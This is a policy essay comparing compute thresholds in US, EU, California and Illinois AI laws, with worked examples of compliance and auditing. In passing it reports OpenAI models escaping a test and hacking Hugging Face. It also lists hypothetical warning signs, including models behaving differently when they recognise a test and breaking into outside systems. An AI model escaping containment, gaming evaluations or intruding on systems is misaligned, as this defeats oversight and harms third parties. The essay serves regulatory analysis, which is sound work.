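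The disadvantage of a relative threshold is that a dangerous model can leave the rule's scope without becoming any safer. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous after another company trains a model twenty times larger. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold makes sense for finding abilities that nobody has studied yet, but much less sense for controlling a known ability as it spreads.

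Efficiency gains make this worse. The compute used for frontier models has grown about four- to fivefold a year, so a relative threshold would rise at about that rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. Together, these rates mean that the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed for that capability would grow by a factor of about 24 to 30 a year. With a fixed threshold, the ratio would grow only sixfold a year.

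A relative threshold also gives one company some influence over everyone else's duties. In the example, a competitor planning a model with 4 × 10^26 operations would have to comply before the record run but not after it. The competitor might not know when it starts training whether it will have to comply, because training can take two to six months and the threshold changes every three months. The regulator could fix the threshold for each run when training begins, but it would still need to know the size of the largest model, which developers often keep secret.

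Combining the two types of threshold would avoid the worst of these problems. Models above a fixed level could still be subject to light requirements, such as a notice and standard tests, while those near the frontier would get a full assessment. A model that had shown a dangerous ability would stay under scrutiny no matter how large later models became.

### 10^25 or 10^26 in Washington

The choice of threshold became a political dispute in the United States in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed federal duties for developers that make models requiring more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

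Anthropic then circulated a draft bill among members of Congress, and *Politico* published a leaked copy in October. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises his statement at length.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the 10^25 FLOPs threshold. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that 10^25 was about a hundredth of the compute associated with leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold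 Could Raise Costs*). He argued that smaller firms and independent developers would find the costs harder to absorb than the big laboratories would.

The main alternative in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, uses the higher number. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Two higher tiers depend on how much a developer and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, puts the "large developer" tier at at least $1 billion of such spending, plus more than $50 million in revenue.

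The table applies the two proposals and a simple 10^25 rule to four invented companies. The money figures are annual and have stayed the same for three years, and the model listed is the largest each company has trained.

| Company | 10^25 FLOP alone | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: $20 million AI revenue, $100 million AI spending, model of 2 × 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
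| Software company: $600 million AI revenue, $50 million AI spending, model of 1.2 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Efficient leading laboratory: $5 billion AI revenue, $3 billion AI spending, model of 6 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Well-funded newcomer: $60 million AI revenue, $400 million AI spending, model of 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Covered as a large developer |

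Sacks's objection is strong against a rule based on 10^25 alone. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run of that size cost about $7 million, and the price has been falling. The objection is weaker against Anthropic's two-part test, because the start-up in the table is far below both money thresholds. *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese business site Huxiu, estimates that only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently meet both parts of the test. That number looks a little low, since Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 also includes one from Nvidia, which can easily spend $1 billion a year on AI.

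Sacks's argument is stronger as a claim about what will "eventually" happen. As training gets cheaper and more companies sell AI products, the 10^25 condition will exclude fewer of them. The software company in the table could then face the same duties as OpenAI because it trained one modest model. Anthropic's framework adjusts the $500 million for inflation, but the AI industry is growing much faster than prices.

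Kaplan's disclosure four days later made Sacks's claim about the size of leading models less convincing. A model can use a small fraction of 10^27 operations and still be among the best. With a 10^26 threshold, the FRONTIER Act wouldn't cover the efficient laboratory until it started a larger training run, even though it might have the most capable model in the country. The newcomer's model is above both compute levels, but Anthropic's framework wouldn't cover the company because it spends $400 million a year, less than the $1 billion threshold.

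The FRONTIER Act's spending test counts AI development spending whether or not a company treats it as an immediate expense for accounting or tax purposes (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). A company therefore can't get under the threshold by spreading the cost over several years in its accounts. But the test also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer that has spent $980 million on everything else would reach the $1 billion threshold by adding $20 million of safety tests. Excluding security and evaluation would remove this small disincentive to spend on them.

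### A low line doesn't make a strict law

Anthropic's draft bill has a lower compute threshold than the FRONTIER Act, but safety advocates consider it weaker. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would require them to be licensed. The licensed evaluators would assess developers in the Act's top tier, "very large". Both bills would also override state frontier AI laws, so a model below the new federal threshold could lose the scrutiny it now gets from a state.

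The draft also sets a much higher threshold for stopping a model than for covering its developer. According to Huxiu, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded the same damage or casualty limits as California's law, and came from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Huxiu adds that no publicly known AI incident has met those conditions.

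It is reasonable to require more evidence for blocking a model than for asking its developer to write a report, because a mistaken block could destroy a product or a company. But Mowshowitz argues that ordinary safety rules, which weigh harms against benefits, are a poor guide when a mistake may be irreversible. He thinks the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterwards, with a quick way for the developer to challenge the decision. Cimino agreed that the threshold can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power to block models, and said the company would continue discussing it.

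### What compliance costs a smaller company

Sacks's argument about small firms depends on how much compliance costs, but EconoTimes reports no figure from him. Anthropic's list of duties gives some idea of the work. A covered developer would publish a safety framework, write a risk report at least every six months, document its major new models, run a security programme with regular penetration tests, and regularly engage an independent evaluator. Much of that work costs about the same however many customers a company has.

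If these duties cost $2 million a year, that would equal about 29 per cent of the $7 million price of renting chips for a run of 10^25 operations, but about 3 per cent of the price for a run of 10^26. Huxiu argues similarly that under Anthropic's proposal, the companies already at the frontier could adapt most cheaply, while any newcomer would have to build the whole apparatus when it crossed the threshold.

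Anthropic's money thresholds reduce this problem but don't remove it. The duties would cost the hypothetical software company $2 million, which is only a third of 1 per cent of its $600 million in AI revenue, so they wouldn't threaten its survival. But they would add more than a fifth to the cost of training its own model, if renting the chips costs $8.4 million. The company might instead license a model from a leading laboratory, which would gain a customer and lose a potential competitor.

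## Who should set, apply and move the threshold?

Any threshold a legislature sets will suit some companies badly, and the fit will get worse as training methods improve. Someone therefore needs the power to exempt a harmless model above the threshold, include a dangerous one below it, and move the threshold. The EU gives all three powers to the European Commission, while California gives none to any official.

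### One model's way through the EU procedure

The EU's procedure is the closest AI counterpart to the SEC's 1999 bulletin on materiality. Officials start with an assumption based on a number, then look at the circumstances. Neither the bulletin nor the Commission's guidelines bind the courts. The European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

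Suppose a company plans a model with 200 billion parameters and will train it on 11.7 trillion tokens, mostly European legal and administrative text. The design formula gives

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (11.7 × 10^12) ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The company finishes this estimate on 1 March 2027 and learns that the model will pass 10^25. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission under the AI Act's procedural rules (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*). Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the guidelines, notes that this deadline can fall before training is complete.

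The company may send, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has no finished model to test in March, so it sends a forecast based on smaller models that it trained in the same way. The company expects the finished model to score far below the leading models in biology and programming.

Training starts on 1 April and lasts 90 days. The model passes 10^25 operations about 71 per cent of the way through, around 4 June, and the full duties start then even if the Commission hasn't replied. The Commission may consider information that arrives after the notification, so the company sends real test results in July. The company has to persuade the Commission, which doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous.

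If the Commission accepts the argument on 1 September, the duties end on the day the company hears of the decision, but they still applied from June to August. If the Commission rejects it, the duties continue. The Commission also says that a decision may set conditions for a future reassessment. For example, an acceptance might lapse if the company later gave the model much more reinforcement learning.

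Suppose the same company trains a second model with only 6 × 10^24 operations, and better methods make it as capable as the leading models. The company doesn't have to notify anyone, but the Commission can designate the model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel that advises it.

To do so, it weighs the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion is decisive.

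A designated provider has to wait six months before it can ask for a reassessment, and it must give new and detailed reasons. If the Commission designated the second model on 1 February 2028, the company could apply on 1 August at the earliest. If the Commission then upheld the designation on 1 November, the company couldn't apply again until May 2029.

### A fixed number for a moving test

The Act's legal test is relative, because a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. But the training-compute threshold for presuming that a model has these capabilities is fixed at 10^25 floating-point operations. As the leading models improve, more models above the threshold will fall short of them, and more providers will have a good argument for an exception, even though the Act treats a successful argument as exceptional.

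The Commission could use its own decisions to judge how well the compute threshold works. If 40 providers notified the Commission in a year and 15 won exceptions, that would suggest the threshold is too low. But if the Commission also had to designate five models below the threshold, raising it would leave more such models to designate individually. Compute would then be a poor way to sort models, and no other compute threshold would fix that. Publishing these totals each year would let outsiders see the pattern without revealing trade secrets.

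### What the Commission has done so far

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission seems not to have posted one on its website by early December 2026, so outsiders had no official way to tell whether it had designated any model.

The explanation may be innocent, since the Commission's enforcement powers are new. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats all of a provider's versions from one large pre-training run as the same model, so this grace period may cover a version released today. A developer could give a model from spring 2025 much more training and a new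 name in late 2026, and still not have to comply until August 2027.

The Commission doesn't seem to have changed the number either. The Act's text as of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25, and the Commission was still displaying that text in late November. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year. Bertuzzi reported for MLex that in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

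The same note gave work on the systemic-risk criteria a low priority. That order is awkward because the criteria will matter more if the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26. It will then have to rely on designation to cover capable models between the old and new levels.

### Three ways to move the number

In the EU, the Commission can move the threshold with a *delegated act*, a measure that changes specified parts of a law without a new statute. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change. Legislators in either place can also move the threshold by passing a new law.

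| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, then three months for objections, or six if either body extends the period | The Commission can leave a review open indefinitely |
| California's yearly review | The Legislature, after the department's recommendation | About a year from the first report, due by 1 January 2027, if an ordinary bill follows | The Legislature can ignore the recommendation |
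| Full statute | The legislature | About eight months for the EU's latest amendments | Every other part of the law is open to change too |

The AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. It gives two examples of relevant developments, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, which could be cited to support opposite changes, one by people who want to extend the rules and the other by people who want to escape them. Better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes each operation cheaper, so a larger number of ordinary companies pass the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

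Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a similar power to rewrite the definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the final law replaced this with recommendations to the Legislature. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that lawmakers wanted a regular review because a model below 10^26 operations can still be risky. It cites DeepSeek's models, which a US government testing centre found far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar American models. That finding is evidence of weak safeguards more than of dangerous capability, so it is a better argument for testing such models than for any particular threshold.

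Singer and colleagues, in their November guide to implementing the law, describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce evidence, which could inform each yearly review. But only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations must produce it. When the department writes its first report, it will therefore have the least evidence about models just below the threshold, which are the ones it most needs to consider. It could ask developers to share test results voluntarily, or use published ones.

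The delay can also leave a new threshold out of date by the time it takes effect. Suppose the department recommends lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^25 operations in January 2027, because that much compute then produces a worrying capability. An ordinary California bill passed that year would take effect in January 2028. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, developers will need only 5 × 10^24 operations for the same capability by then.

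A full statute can be as quick as the other routes when legislators are in a hurry. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). The Parliament and the Council adopted them on 8 July 2026, and they took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules they postponed would have applied. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces more than thirty amendments, but none to Articles 51 to 55, which contain the systemic-risk threshold and most of the duties on model providers. Legislators left the threshold unchanged while amending the Act, even though experts and governments were calling for a new number. They may have thought that the Commission could already change it.

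### Speed, predictability and lobbying

A threshold that officials can change quickly is harder for developers to plan around. A developer that has reserved chips for a run of 8 × 10^24 operations would have reason to complain if the Commission lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24 halfway through training. Officials could avoid most of this disruption by announcing changes on a fixed date each year, giving six months' notice, and applying the old threshold to any run that had already started.

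A legislature could also limit how far officials may move the threshold. If they could change it by at most a factor of three a year, a threshold of 10^25 could rise to 9 × 10^25 or fall to 1.1 × 10^24 within two years. That is enough to correct a serious mistake, and any larger change would still need a vote.

Lobbyists will try to influence the threshold whoever sets it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the technology industry's lobbying weakened SB 53 before it passed. But companies sometimes seek stricter rules. OpenAI opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A legislature that waits for such incidents will tend to move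 the threshold only after harm has occurred.

If a legislature has to vote on each change to the threshold, lobbyists can use the vote to reopen the audit requirements, the penalties and the rest of the law. An agency can change the threshold without reopening the rest, but fewer people watch its decisions, and a few well-funded companies can supply most of the technical submissions. The agency should therefore have to publish the submissions and the reasons for its decision.

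On balance, an agency seems the better choice, provided it has to decide by a set date. The Commission can change the threshold but has no deadline for doing so, while California's department has a yearly deadline but can't make the change itself. An agency with both the power and a yearly deadline would at least have to explain each year why it had left the threshold unchanged.

### Who applies the judgement?

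The outside auditor, not the company being audited, sets the materiality limit, and inspectors then check the auditor's work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least every three years. American auditors keep the limit confidential, but auditors of large listed companies in Britain have had to publish and explain it since 2013. Shareholders there can therefore question a change, such as a rise from £5 million to £8 million while profits stay flat.

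AI developers mostly choose their own capability thresholds. An Illinois law will require outside audits of large developers from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law also sets rules for publishing the auditors' reports, and a federal standard can replace it only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

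The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, but the law leaves the developer to set its own risk thresholds. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards once a model scores 60 per cent on a biology test. The auditor can report that a model scored 64 per cent and got no extra safeguards, but it may have no grounds for saying that the threshold should have been 40 per cent.

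*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors compare a company's practices with the law and industry best practice as well as with the company's own policy. Auditors could choose their own measures and would examine the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models. The proposal would deal with the 60 per cent problem only if "best practice" meant something stricter than what most companies already do.

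The proposal describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and rely less on the company's word. Only at the top level could they rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible. A clean audit report in Illinois in 2028 will therefore probably be good evidence if the developer is honest, but weaker evidence otherwise.

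Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and suggest that the conclusions should lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. If an auditor finished in January and the developer deployed a much stronger model in March, the published report would describe the wrong model for most of the year. Auditing the affected parts again after each major release would fix this but cost more.

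A compute threshold can also miss frontier systems. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimate, a developer could match last year's best model with a sixth of the compute. If that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the developer would need 5 × 10^25, so Illinois wouldn't require an audit.

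The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the Illinois law mentions no inspections of auditors. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, California has passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, but the full registry isn't due until January 2029. The first Illinois audits can fall due a year earlier.

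Few people have the necessary expertise, and they change employers. Since working on Singer and colleagues' guide, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives reports of AI incidents, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but an auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year may be reluctant to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving in either direction, disclosure of financial ties, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Waiting periods would temporarily shrink an already small pool of auditors, which is a reason to start training more before the law requires audits.

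### A list of circumstances for AI

Regulators could borrow the SEC staff's method as well as the institutions around it. No AI law has an equivalent of the 1999 bulletin's list of circumstances for models below a compute threshold. The examples below show what such a list might look like, applied to a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold.

| Circumstance | Example |
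|---|---|
| Tests can't rule out a dangerous ability | Novices did better with the model in a laboratory trial, but the trial was too small to be conclusive |
| The model is much stronger than its compute suggests | It matches a model that took five times as many operations |
| It falls just below a limit after a change in the test | It scores 59 against a limit of 60, and the developer has just dropped ten questions |
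| It behaves differently when it recognises a test | It refuses dangerous requests in tests but answers some of them in ordinary use |
| The developer uses it to build other models | It designs and runs most of the experiments for its successor |
| Nobody can withdraw it | The developer has published the weights, or thieves have copied them |
| It supplies what other models lack | A weaker model without safeguards can finish an attack with its help |
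| The people judging it gain from a reassuring result | The safety team's bonuses depend on the release date |
| It has already caused a near miss | It broke into an outside company's computers during a test |

Several rows adapt items from the accounting list. The bonus row is based on the bulletin's item on managers' pay, and the row about a score just below a limit is based on its item on errors that hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations. Other rows have no parallel in accounting, because a company can correct a published profit figure but can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

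When a model matches one row, the regulator should look more closely before imposing the full set of duties. For the model that scored 59, the regulator could ask for its score on the original questions, which might take an afternoon. If the model also designs its successor and its developer plans to publish the weights, the case for a full outside assessment is much stronger.

The list should only be used to add models to those that get intensive scrutiny. If it could also exempt them, a developer above the threshold could argue that its model was harmless because no row applied. Some companies have defended large accounting errors in this way. Developers should also have to address every row, so that they can't leave out the ones that count against them.

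In the EU, the Commission could add some of these circumstances to Annex XIII through a delegated act. The present criteria mostly cover a model's size, ability and reach, and barely cover whether anyone can withdraw it or whether its test results are reliable. But the Commission can designate a model only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A badly designed bonus scheme at the developer doesn't show that a model meets this condition, although it is a good reason to have someone else repeat the developer's evaluation.

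### What accounting can't supply

Accountants know they are informing the decisions of investors, who differ in their appetite for risk but all want to know what a company is worth. A court can therefore ask what a reasonable investor would consider important. AI safety has no agreed equivalent of the investor. A customer wants a capable model, a shareholder may want an early release, and a patient whose hospital loses its computers in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

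A regulator could instead ask whether a fact would probably change the tests or safeguards that a competent official requires. This question is workable, but the answer depends on how much risk the official should tolerate, which no legislature has settled.

Accountants also measure errors and profit in the same unit, money, so they can express an error as a percentage of profit. Nobody can express 6 × 10^25 operations as a percentage of an acceptable level of danger, so AI regulators have no equivalent of the 5 per cent convention to adopt, even as a starting point.

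The third thing missing is a long record of mistakes. When SEC staff wrote their bulletin, they had decades of misstated accounts to learn from, and could see what small errors had concealed. The oldest duties that depend on a compute threshold in the five AI laws date from August 2025. Disasters, if they come, may also be too rare to show whether a threshold works. Suppose a law covers 50 models, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance of five years without one is

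0.999^250 ≈ 78 per cent

even if the law does nothing at all. Five quiet years would therefore tell a regulator very little.

Near misses are more common, so regulators can learn from them sooner. Singer and colleagues note that AI models have already exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. But regulators can learn only from incidents they hear about, and the California, New York and Illinois laws don't require a developer to report them if it has never started a training run above 10^26 operations.
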